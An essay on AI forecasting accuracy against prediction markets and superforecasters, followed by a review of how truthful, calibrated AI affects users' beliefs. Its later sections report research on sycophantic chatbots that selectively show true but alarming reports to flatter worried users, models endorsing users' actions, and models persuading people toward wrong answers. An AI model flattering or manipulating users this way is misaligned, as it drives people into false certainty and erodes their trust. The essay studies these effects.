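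According to Good Judgment, its superforecasters did better than the market on interest-rate decisions. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they gave it a probability of 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The cut is only weak evidence that their forecast was better. If the best available probability was 95%, a forecast of 92% had a better expected score than a forecast of 100%, even though 100% got the better score once the cut happened.

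### The market price as a yardstick

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tests whether an AI system that can read a good forecast before giving its own improves on what it read. Dominus is a pseudonym, and the analysis uses ForecastBench's public data and code to recompute results for more than 423,000 forecasts on market questions that had been settled by August 2026.

ForecastBench already contains most of the test. To adjust for difficulty, it subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's squared error on each market question. An average below zero means the forecaster did better than the market. Dominus calculated this average for all 527 entries with at least 50 settled market questions, then repeatedly drew random samples of each entry's questions to see how much the average could have changed by luck.

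With so many entries, some will look better than the market by luck. Dominus therefore applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were worse than the market and none was better.

Dominus writes that the 442 did worse than the price they were shown, but the test uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer. On the 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the displayed price. Someone who copied the displayed price would therefore have done worse than the market in this test, so the result is less damning than it sounds. Dominus also makes the fairer comparison, with the displayed price, though without the same allowance for luck. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 did no better than they would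 have by copying that price.

If both prices were the best available probabilities at the time, the improvement of 0.0076 between them equals the average squared movement of the price, which corresponds to a typical movement of about nine percentage points. Ten days of news would then have lowered the floor by about 9%. To match that by reasoning alone, a forecaster would have had to find mistakes of the same size in the older price.

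Most AI systems didn't find such mistakes. ForecastBench tested its own set of models on the same questions with and without the market price, using an index on which forecasting 50% every time scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The models' median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but copying the price would have scored 70.9. Like the people in experiments on advice, the models benefited greatly from a better forecast but would have benefited more by adopting it outright.

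Two entries may really have beaten the market. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on their 57 settled market questions, against 0.100 for the newer price. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Cassi's system beat the price by 0.022, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance 0.4% of the time. Neither result is statistically significant after correction for 527 tests. Dominus argues that these two entries don't need the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

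For the superforecasters that seems fair, because ForecastBench chose them as its human benchmark before anyone knew their scores. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled out its system for topping the leaderboard, which is based on many of the same questions. Choosing the best of several hundred entries and then testing it on the results that put it first usually exaggerates its advantage. The superforecasters' result is therefore the better evidence that market prices contain some correctable error, though it comes from only 57 questions.

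The US elections of November 2026 provide another small piece of evidence. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts made the day before the vote for 16 races. If the Democrat won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished, the superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 (lower is better). If the Republican won there, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

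Sixteen races on one night provide much less evidence than 16 unrelated questions. The superforecasters gave the Democrats higher chances than Polymarket did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and the Democrats won all four. Those races account for about four fifths of the difference in scores (on the assumption about Alaska). A single cause, such as a national swing that the polls underestimated, could explain all four results. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. If he had lost, the overall difference in scores would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004.

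### Professionals against bots

Metaculus avoids some of ForecastBench's problems by giving people and machines the same questions at about the same time. It compares the median forecast of ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, with the median forecast of ten AI bots. It chooses the bots by their results on other questions, so it doesn't favour bots that were lucky on the shared ones. The Pros have three days for each question and can discuss it among themselves without the bots seeing what they say.

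For a yes-or-no question where the event happens, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability),

and if it doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities of "no". A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well. The table shows the Pros' average lead. Its last column translates the lead into the probability that the Pros would have given to what happened, if the bots had given it 50%.

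| Season | Pros' lead | 95% margin of error | Pros' probability when the bots say 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 | 56.0% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 | 54.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 | 59.7% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 | 61.1% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6 to 7 | 50.1% |

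The summer result comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Its margin of error, estimated here from the published p-value of 0.935, is wide enough that either side could really have been ahead by several points. The spring result was less even than the average suggests. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by more when they won.

Individual Pros have kept a clearer lead. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. In summer only four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Bots appear to be doing better in the open Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places. These were interim standings, and de Neufville has been working with a company that makes such bots. But a year earlier he had written that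 language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, so the results changed his mind.

Large teams of bots did worse than small teams of the best bots. In summer, Wilson found that the ten best bots trailed the Pros by 0.26 points, while the median of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. In spring, the best bot alone trailed by 4.5 points, teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2, and larger teams did worse. One would expect this if the weaker bots share errors, because the median protects a team from a few wild forecasts but not from a mistake that most of its members make.

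The spring contest also provided evidence that some AI forecasters were still well above the floor. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots in which both bots used the same model but one reasoned for longer, and the longer-reasoning bot did better in all eight. With longer reasoning, GPT-5.1's average score relative to the other bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points. If the two versions found much the same articles, the weaker one's forecasts contained correctable error. Switching search tools made no clear difference in a similar test with another model. The Pros' forecasts may also contain correctable error, but their narrow lead doesn't measure it, because two teams can score about the same whether both are at the floor or equally far above it.

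### The dispute over remaining room

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the 2010 study of football and films, thinks the best forecasters may already be close to the limit. Scott Alexander disagrees. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he summarizes Reeves's argument and gives about a 70% chance that AI will far outperform the best human forecasters.

Alexander begins with the markets' small advantage in the 2010 study. That advantage is small compared with the total error, but fairly large compared with what anyone has managed to predict. The three-number formula predicted football margins 0.8 points better than the home-team rule, and the market improved on the formula by another 0.4 points. The market's gain over the formula was therefore half as large as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were.

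Alexander then argues that world events are more predictable than sport. On Metaculus, the Pros' Brier score is 0.13 better than saying 50% every time, while the football market's was only 0.04 better. Saying 50% is too easy to beat, because about 70% of Metaculus questions resolve to "no". Someone who said 30% every time would score 0.21. The Pros beat that score by about 0.09, and the football market beat the home-team rule by about 0.03. The ratio is still about three to one, so his argument still holds.

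We can learn little about the floor in politics from a floor measured in football. The Pros may still have little left to gain, because politics may be more predictable than football and they may already have found nearly everything that can be predicted. On these figures they score about 0.12, so further improvement could lower their score by at most that amount.

Alexander uses three analogies to estimate how much an ideal AI forecaster might improve on prediction markets. The lowest estimate assumes that AI will improve on the best people by as much as betting markets improved on simple formulas. The middle one is based on the lead of Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, over ordinary superforecasters. The highest is based on chess, where programs can now give top players a handicap of more than two pawns and still win. He converts each into a score, and then into the average probability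 the AI would give to events that will happen but that a good market prices at 50%. These probabilities are 54%, 56% and 62%, so he concludes that AI could improve on markets by 4 to 12 percentage points.

These figures are easy to misread. An AI system that always moved from 50% to 54% when the event was going to happen, and to 46% when it wasn't, would have sorted the events perfectly. Anyone who noticed could replace 54% with 100%. A realistic system would make larger moves, some of them in the wrong direction, and the average would be 54%. For a calibrated forecaster who starts from a calibrated 50%,

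average probability given to events that happen = 0.5 + 2 × average squared move.

Suppose she says 64% half of the time and 36% the other half. Among events that happen, she will have said 64% for 64% of them and 36% for the rest, so her average forecast for these events is 54%. Because the average squared move is also the expected Brier gain, the formula converts Alexander's estimates as follows.

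| Analogy | Average probability for events that happen | Typical move from 50% | Expected Brier gain | Share of 0.25 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From simple formulas to betting markets | 54% | 14 points | 0.02 | 8% |
| From superforecasters to Samotsvety | 56% | 17 points | 0.03 | 12% |
| From top chess players to chess programs | 62% | 24 points | 0.06 | 24% |

A difference of 4 to 12 percentage points is larger than it sounds. Even the lowest estimate requires evidence or reasoning as good as a source that is right 64% of the time about an event that a strong market prices at about 50%.

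The lowest estimate, Alexander's 54%, is also consistent with the study it comes from. In 2010 the markets reduced the root mean squared error by 3% for football and 6% for films, or the squared error by about 6% and 12%. Applying those percentages to a score of 0.25 gives an average probability between 53% and 56%. This confirms his arithmetic but not the analogy, because the gap between a formula and a market in 2010 doesn't determine the gap between a superforecaster and an ideal AI.

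The higher estimates have weaker support. Samotsvety published its own track record, which Alexander himself calls something of an advertisement. Chess is an odder comparison, since both players can see the whole board and a perfect reasoner could in principle work out the best move. Programs beat people at chess by making better use of the same evidence. This suggests that even the best human reasoners could use their evidence much better, but it doesn't show how much of the uncertainty about a war or an election better reasoning could remove. Alexander also warns that he made some of the conversions with rough calculations and help from AI.

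Another test compares his range with results forecasters have already achieved. The range applies to markets at 50%, where there is most to gain, but half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. The newer market price has an average Brier score of about 0.077. If an ideal forecaster could remove 8% to 24% of that, the gain would be 0.006 to 0.018. Dominus estimated that the superforecasters were already ahead by 0.017 and Cassi's system by 0.022.

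If those estimates are right, the best forecasters have already gained as much over these markets as Alexander's highest analogy allows, and his range is too low. But the margins of error run from 0.002 to 0.035 for the superforecasters and from 0.006 to 0.040 for Cassi, so the true advantages may be much smaller. Some of the markets in ForecastBench may also be weaker than the expert market he had in mind. A range of 4 to 12 points is a reasonable guess for an evenly balanced question, but the evidence doesn't rule out a figure well outside it.

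An average over all subjects could also hide large differences between them. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander points out that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did so in November. One such surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But if the forecasts are too low every year, an advisor could improve them by raising them, without knowing anything new about AI. Some experts Alexander consulted don't agree that there is a problem.

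Forecasters may also be worse at questions that rarely appear in contests. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. That test was about a year old when Alexander described it, so newer systems may do better.

Alexander goes further for some long-range questions, suggesting that someone with a perfect understanding of AI and economics could know almost everything relevant to whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That seems too optimistic, because the answer also depends on future elections, laws and wars, and on decisions people haven't made yet.

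### If scores stop improving

Alexander expects AI forecasts to settle the argument within a year or two. He thinks AI accuracy will level off slightly above people's if people are already near the limit, and will keep improving if they aren't. Continued improvement would show that people had been well short of the limit, at least if AI had no better evidence than they did, but a plateau would be much harder to interpret.

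Forecasting bots have already improved after seeming to reach a limit. Metaculus found "no clear trend" in the bots' performance against its Pro forecasters over four contests between summer 2024 and summer 2025, and the bots' worst result came in the last contest. By spring 2026, the gap had almost disappeared. Either the bots' makers hadn't yet found a better method in 2025, or the contests were too small to show the progress they were making.

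A forecaster's score can also change even if the forecasts stay the same. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. Dominus traced the fall to harder questions entering the pool used to set the scoring scale. Similarly, an improving system could appear to make no progress if its questions were getting harder.

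If forecasters rely on one another, their accuracy can also stop improving at the same point. Of the 531 sets of forecasts that Dominus examined for copying, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. Systems that start from the price and change it only slightly will score about the same as the market, however wrong the price is. Traders who consult those systems could then move the price even closer to the systems' forecasts. An observer who sees people, markets and machines agree might mistake a shared error for the best available probability.

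Even if forecasters plateaued at the true floor, that floor would apply only to the evidence they were using. New satellites, faster economic statistics or better access to private information could lower it again, just as ten days of news lowered it for the market prices on ForecastBench.

A plateau would be stronger evidence of a limit if forecasters with different methods and sources reached the same score independently, and if no fact available at the time could have improved their forecasts. Football comes closest to meeting this standard. The market, the contest and the formula had similar scores, and adding the teams' identities to the market's prediction didn't improve it. Alexander also had an AI coding agent repeat the 2010 comparison with recent sports bets on Polymarket and Kalshi, another betting site. The agent reported nearly identical results, even though betting has grown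 enormously since then, but Alexander couldn't follow all of its reasoning and doesn't vouch for it. If the result holds, public evidence about a football game may not allow much better predictions, but a team doctor who knew that the quarterback was hiding an injury could still beat the market.

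## Would more truthful AI make its users' beliefs more accurate?

The best AI forecasters now match the best human ones, but most people put their questions to a general chatbot. Developers can try to make such a chatbot more truthful, for example by training it to state fewer falsehoods or to express its uncertainty more accurately. For settled facts, it is reasonable to expect users' beliefs to become more accurate to the same degree. For uncertain events, the improvement is often much smaller, and an AI system that states only true things can still make its users' beliefs less accurate.

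### Truthful, honest and calibrated

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call an AI system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. A system that believes a broken mirror brings bad luck, and says so, is honest but not truthful. If a system mistakenly believes that a bridge is safe and tells someone it is unsafe in order to deceive them, its statement is true but dishonest. An honest system whose beliefs are all true is also truthful.

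Evans and colleagues would rather enforce truthfulness than honesty, because outsiders can compare a statement with the world but cannot reliably read an AI system's beliefs. They also argue that if training rewards a system for both honesty and some profitable falsehood, the system may come to believe the falsehood and so state it honestly. A system that never states anything passes tests of both truthfulness and honesty, so a useful standard must also reward answering.

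Neither definition fits a forecast. Suppose an AI system gives a 70% chance that US strikes on Iran will pause by 31 December. Whether or not the pause happens, the outcome doesn't make the forecast true or false, since 70% allows for both. Some related statements are true or false, such as that traders on Polymarket give the pause a 70% chance. But the only way to check the system's own number against outcomes is to test the system's calibration over many events.

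Evans and colleagues would still treat a probability as a falsehood if it clearly conflicts with the evidence. A judge could check a claim about the weather on some date next year against the usual weather for that place and season. This would expose a system that gave 95% to an event with an even chance, but not one that gave 80% when the best available probability was 70%, because careful people can disagree by that much.

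Calibration is a weak standard by itself, since a system could meet it by quoting base rates. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give a similar example for factual questions in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. A system that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

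Even a perfectly calibrated system can lie. Evans and colleagues imagine one that gives a 90% probability to ten statements, nine clearly true and one clearly false. Its calibration is perfect because nine in ten are true, but a user who trusts it has a squared error of 0.81 on the false statement. Someone who wants to deceive her could choose that statement for its effect. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, penalize this because they reward resolution as well as calibration. The system's average Brier score is 0.09, when it could have scored zero.

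### The advocates' case

Evans and colleagues argue that when an AI system states a falsehood, listeners who believe it end up with less accurate beliefs and may act on the error. For example, someone whose insurer's chatbot wrongly tells her that her policy excludes a treatment may go without it. If listeners don't believe the falsehood, and can't tell the system's false statements from its true ones, they will end up rejecting truths as well. More truthful AI would reduce both problems. Evans and colleagues expect benefits for science, elections and trust between people who would otherwise have to check everything.

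The argument is strong for facts but applies less to forecasts, because a system can forecast badly without stating a falsehood. Evans and colleagues describe an indirect way truthfulness could help. Nobody can settle what minimum wages do to employment, but a truthful system could report what surveys of economists have found and summarize the main arguments, much as a knowledgeable journalist would. This is new evidence for a user who hadn't known it, and it can lower the floor on her error.

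Later advocates want tools that do more than avoid falsehoods. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes five such tools, including one that would add helpful context to misleading content anywhere on the internet. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* suggests that society might settle into a state that rewards honesty if people could more easily track who is trustworthy. Forethought's *AI for epistemics* adds that AI can bring knowledge from specialist communities to people who need it. It also warns that AI could confuse or manipulate people, and that early gains or losses could lead to further ones.

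A reader who replied to that article on the forum LessWrong doubted that the benefits were arriving. AI reasoning has improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where a system quickly learns whether it was right, and much less in economics or long-term strategy. The reader still couldn't trust a chatbot to judge the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field. Another reader expected general reasoning to improve as AI systems get better at monitoring their own thinking. Forecasting falls between fields like mathematics and fields like long-term strategy, because every question eventually gets an answer, but the answer may take months or years.

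### From the AI's answer to the user's belief

For a forecast to improve a user's belief, the AI's probability must be better than hers, she must understand what the AI means, and she must move towards it. Suppose she gives the pause in strikes a 90% probability when the evidence supports 70%, and the AI correctly estimates 70%. In the second row of the table, the AI writes that a pause is "likely", which she takes to mean 85%. The weight of 39% is the average Bailey and colleagues found in experiments on advice.

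| What the user does | Final belief | Expected Brier score | Correctable error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 90% | 0.250 | 0% |
| Reads its answer as 85% and moves 39% of the way | 88% | 0.243 | 19% |
| Reads its answer as 70% and moves 39% of the way | 82% | 0.225 | 63% |
| Reads its answer as 70% and adopts it | 70% | 0.210 | 100% |

The AI's forecast is equally good in every row, but in the second row the user gets only one fifth of its value because the AI uses a vague word and the user is cautious.

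### Guessing on factual questions

Leading models have far more factual knowledge than their users but still guess when they lack an answer. Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, not by getting better at recognizing which facts they lack. They measure this recognition by picking one right and one wrong answer at random and checking how often the model is more confident in the right one. Chance would give 50%, and in the studies they review the figure is usually between 70% and 85%.

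That isn't enough to eliminate errors without losing many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has a figure of 71% for separating right answers from wrong ones. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining to answer, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With a figure of 85%, it would still withhold about 28% of them, and the loss becomes negligible only at 95% or above. Most developers seem unwilling to give up so many correct answers. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual questions, most leading models rarely declined to answer and so stated many falsehoods, while the more cautious models gave up correct answers. Some of the reviewed measurements come from models as old as GPT-4, so the newest models may separate right answers from wrong ones better than these measurements suggest.

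An AI that is unsure of an answer can give it with a probability instead of bluffing or staying silent. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, a user who wants an accurate probability is better off hearing it with the 60% attached than hearing nothing. Yona and colleagues propose a similar approach called faithful uncertainty, in which the AI sounds confident only if it would give the same answer when asked again. This would stop it from bluffing, but it would not correct the errors it makes every time.

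When a question is about a future event, repeating it tests whether a system's probability estimate is consistent. If the system gives 70% on every run, the estimate is consistent, but the outcome is still uncertain.

### What users hear

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge an AI's reliability from the way it writes. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. The table shows how often the participants and the model each gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one.

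| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People reading its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| A version of GPT-4o, short answers | 78% | 59% |

Most of the models' useful information about their own reliability never reached the reader. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to earn trust through fuller explanations. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) also warns that such explanations can become too long and hard to follow.

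Readers were much less confident in an answer that began with "I am not sure" than in one that began with "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's own confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Readers' own answers did not become more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the correct one. The Brier score of a reader's probabilities can still improve, because she no longer gives 95% to answers that are right half the time.

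*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI system as calibrated if people who read its text go on to make calibrated forecasts. A small model, Llama 2 7B, first wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a second model merged them into one paragraph whose stated confidence in each claim reflected how often it appeared. If 90% of the drafts gave one answer and 5% gave another, the summary would include those percentages. After learning to write such summaries, the small model practised on further questions. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the right answer after seeing its paragraph. This is a proper score, so the model couldn't earn the highest reward by quoting its average accuracy every time.

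Human readers of the trained model's text made much better calibrated forecasts than people who read text from a version trained only to be correct, and their answers were at least as accurate. Readers of the small model's text were about as well calibrated as readers of GPT-4's, although GPT-4 knew far more. An AI system can therefore communicate its uncertainty well without being especially knowledgeable. But the questions were about settled facts, such as trivia and biology, and the researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew. The experiment shows that readers can extract a good probability from prose, but not that they would adopt it if they had opinions of their own.

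Steyvers and colleagues let people choose their own answers to difficult multiple-choice questions. People chose the AI's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right 39% of the time. People seem willing to follow an AI system on subjects they know nothing about. The low weights people give advice in experiments come largely from questions where they had already committed to an estimate.

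### Three kinds of question

Even if the AI gives the best possible answer and the user adopts it in full, how much her accuracy improves depends on the kind of question. Imagine three users who each have an expected Brier score of 0.25. The first gives a 50% chance that US strikes hit Qeshm Island at the start of November, because she doesn't know that they did. The second has read the news about a pause in the strikes and gives the pause a 90% chance, although the news supports 70%. The third gives a 50% chance to an event for which all the evidence anyone has supports 50%.

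| Kind of question | User's belief | Best available probability | Score after perfect advice | Share of 0.25 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A settled fact that the user lacks | 50% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Public evidence that she has processed badly | 90% | 70% | 0.21 | 16% |
| An event uncertain to everyone | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0% |

Training an AI system to state fewer falsehoods helps mainly with questions like the first user's, where it can remove the whole error. The second user needs an AI that reasons well about evidence. The 16% is only an example, and a user who had ignored a low base rate could gain much more. Satopää and colleagues' estimates suggest that untrained forecasters could gain much more here than superforecasters. The AI cannot help the third user, although its answers can easily sound helpful.

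### When the AI has read more than its user

An advocate can fairly reply that few real users are in the third user's position. Most people who wonder about a pause in the strikes have read a handful of articles, while an AI system with web search can read hundreds. Someone who hasn't followed the story is uncertain partly because she doesn't know the news and partly because nobody can be sure what will happen. If she says 50% when the news supports 70%, her expected score is also 0.25, but she could lower it to 0.21 by changing her answer to 70%.

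The size of this advantage depends on the AI. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives scores from ForecastBench. Harford explains that the benchmark's index works as if a forecaster with a score of 68.9 had given 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't. Squaring the distance from a perfect 100 therefore gives an approximate Brier score.

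| Forecaster | ForecastBench score | Approximate Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialized AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| General models without special tuning | just over 61 | 0.15 |

An ordinary person who adopted the best system's forecasts would have lowered her expected score by about 30%. Copying a general model with no special tuning would have made her score slightly worse. Since the groups answered different questions, the small gap between ordinary people and general models may not be real, and it may also be closing. Alexander puts general models only about six months behind the specialized systems and expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026.

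The advantage mostly disappears when AI systems are compared with a market price. Traders have read the news too, and most AI systems on ForecastBench did no better than they would have by copying the price they were shown. A user who already relies on the price has little to gain from asking a chatbot. But prediction markets cover only a small range of questions of general interest, as Alexander points out, and hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Someone who wants to know whether a local factory will close has no price to look up. An AI system therefore generally has no informational edge over a busy market, but it usually has one over the user.

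### Why a bad push can cost more than good advice gains

The third user can't gain from advice, but she can lose. If an AI system persuades her that an evenly balanced event has a 95% chance, her expected Brier score rises from 0.25 to

0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.95² = 0.4525.

The increase of 0.2025 is 0.45 squared, because she moved 45 points. Fully correcting a 10-point error lowers the expected loss by 0.01, so one such push cancels the benefit of about 20 of these corrections. Under the logarithmic score, her expected loss more than doubles, from 0.69 to 1.52.

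The Brier score treats gains and losses alike. If the user had started at 95% and the AI had brought her back to 50%, she would have gained the same 0.2025, so correcting a large error is worth as much as preventing one of the same size. The asymmetry comes from where users start. Advice can improve a user's score by at most the square of her existing error, while the most it can worsen her score depends on how much further from the right probability she could move. Someone who says 80% when 70% is right can gain 0.01 from perfect advice. If the AI agrees with her enthusiastically and she moves up to 95%, she loses 0.0525, about five times as much.

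Users who give little weight to advice are partly protected. A user who moves 39% of the way from 50% towards 95% ends up at about 68%, and her expected score worsens only to 0.28. But a conversation gives the AI many chances to persuade her. If she moved 30% of the remaining distance after each of five replies, she would reach 87%.

For uncertain events, it may matter more to stop an AI system from inflating its users' confidence than to make its forecasts slightly more accurate. A system that reported its best estimate regardless of what the user thought would serve both aims. But developers can pursue either one alone, because teaching a model more facts doesn't stop it from agreeing with everybody, and a model that never flatters its users may still forecast poorly.

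### Flattery

Researchers call an AI system sycophantic if it tends to agree with users and validate their opinions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One cause is training on human ratings, since people tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

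A rule against falsehoods would not solve this problem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two new reports and shows her one. Vaccines are safe, so each report has a 60% chance of being reassuring and a 40% chance of being alarming. If vaccines were dangerous, the chances would be reversed.

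Suppose she says that she is worried. An impartial chatbot would pick one of the two reports at random and show her an alarming one 40% of the time. A flattering chatbot that never lies shows her an alarming one whenever either report is alarming, which is 64% of the time. If she thinks the chatbot is impartial, each alarming report raises her odds of danger by half, and the first one takes her from 50% to 60%. As she grows more worried, she voices the worry more often, so the chatbot selects alarming reports more often. Although every report is true, her beliefs move away from the truth on average for as long as she keeps voicing her fears.

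Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each degree of flattery, and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the falsehood. With a chatbot that flattered constantly and could invent reports, this happened in half of the conversations. It happened less often when the chatbot could give only true reports. But even a truthful chatbot that flattered in only one round out of ten made users falsely certain significantly more often than an impartial one did.

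The "ideal Bayesians" of the title reason perfectly from the false assumption that a flattering chatbot is impartial, so the result doesn't contradict Good's theorem that free evidence never hurts in expectation. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter her and tries to work out how much, and she did far better. If she starts at 50%, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood only through evidence that would be 99 times as likely if the falsehood were true. Averaged over the degrees of flattery she thought possible, such evidence appears in at most one in 99 conversations. Moderate flattery still misled her more often than an impartial chatbot did. True statements selected to flatter her were more dangerous than invented ones, probably because they left fewer signs of flattery.

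The simulated user has no other source of information and can't ask what the chatbot left out. As a remedy, Evans and colleagues suggest asking a truthful system whether a day of independent research would change the user's mind, or whether an outside auditor would call the conversation misleading. In the vaccine example, asking for both reports every time would remove the bias. The simulations don't test this remedy, and people who enjoy agreement may not think to ask.

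An experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) supports the basic mechanism. 557 people tried to discover a rule behind sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". A chatbot then gave them more examples that fit the rule. 8-10-12 fits both rules, so it can't expose the mistake, but 14-6-20 rules out the narrower one.

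| How the chatbot chose examples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction about examples, but told to be enthusiastic and agreeable | 11.8% |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Default behaviour of GPT-5.1 | 5.9% |

The default chatbot did about as badly as the one designed to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. People who saw random examples were five times as likely to find the rule. More of them dropped out before the end, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. However, the difference between confirming and contradicting examples could have been due to chance, and a three-round number puzzle is very different from a belief about a war. The random examples also gave people evidence that the default chatbot's examples lacked,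 so the experiment measures what people lose when an AI system gives them uninformative evidence that they mistake for informative evidence.

Most other experiments on flattery measure confidence, because their topics have no agreed answer. In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to repair a personal conflict and more convinced that they were in the right. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to Batista and Griffiths, it found that brief conversations with flattering models made people's views more extreme and more certain, and that people rated the flattering answers as better. If users prefer a system that misleads them, its developer has little commercial reason to change it.

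### Persuasion

An AI system can also move people towards a view they didn't start with. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people ten two-choice questions about trivia, illusions and future events. Some answered alone. Others chatted with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on about half the questions and for the wrong one on the rest. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers and knew that the advice might not be helpful.

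| Help received | Right answers when it argued for the truth | Right answers when it argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| A paid human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

When Claude argued for the truth, it corrected about 41% of people's errors, but when it argued for falsehoods, it turned only about 22% of their correct answers into errors. People were therefore better at resisting falsehoods than truths. However, they started with far more right answers than wrong ones, so arguing for falsehoods lowered their accuracy by 15.1 points, while arguing for the truth raised it by 12.2. At these rates, Claude would have to argue for the truth at least 55% of the time for people to benefit. In a second experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, the gain was 8.3 points and the loss 17.5, which raises the threshold to 68%.

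A good AI system is well above both thresholds on settled facts, so its persuasion can do a lot of good there. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations with GPT-4 durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But when an event is equally likely to happen or not, a system that argues firmly for one side will be right only half the time, which is below both thresholds, however truthful its individual statements are. The thresholds are rough, since people would probably trust a more reliable system more, and they are based on all kinds of questions pooled together.

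Claude seems to have been more persuasive than the human persuaders partly because it sounded more certain. It used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and people complied more with persuaders who used such words. Hedging words had no measurable effect on compliance, although an explicit "I am not sure" had a large effect on readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. To help users notice its doubts, an AI system should probably state them plainly at the start or express them as a number.

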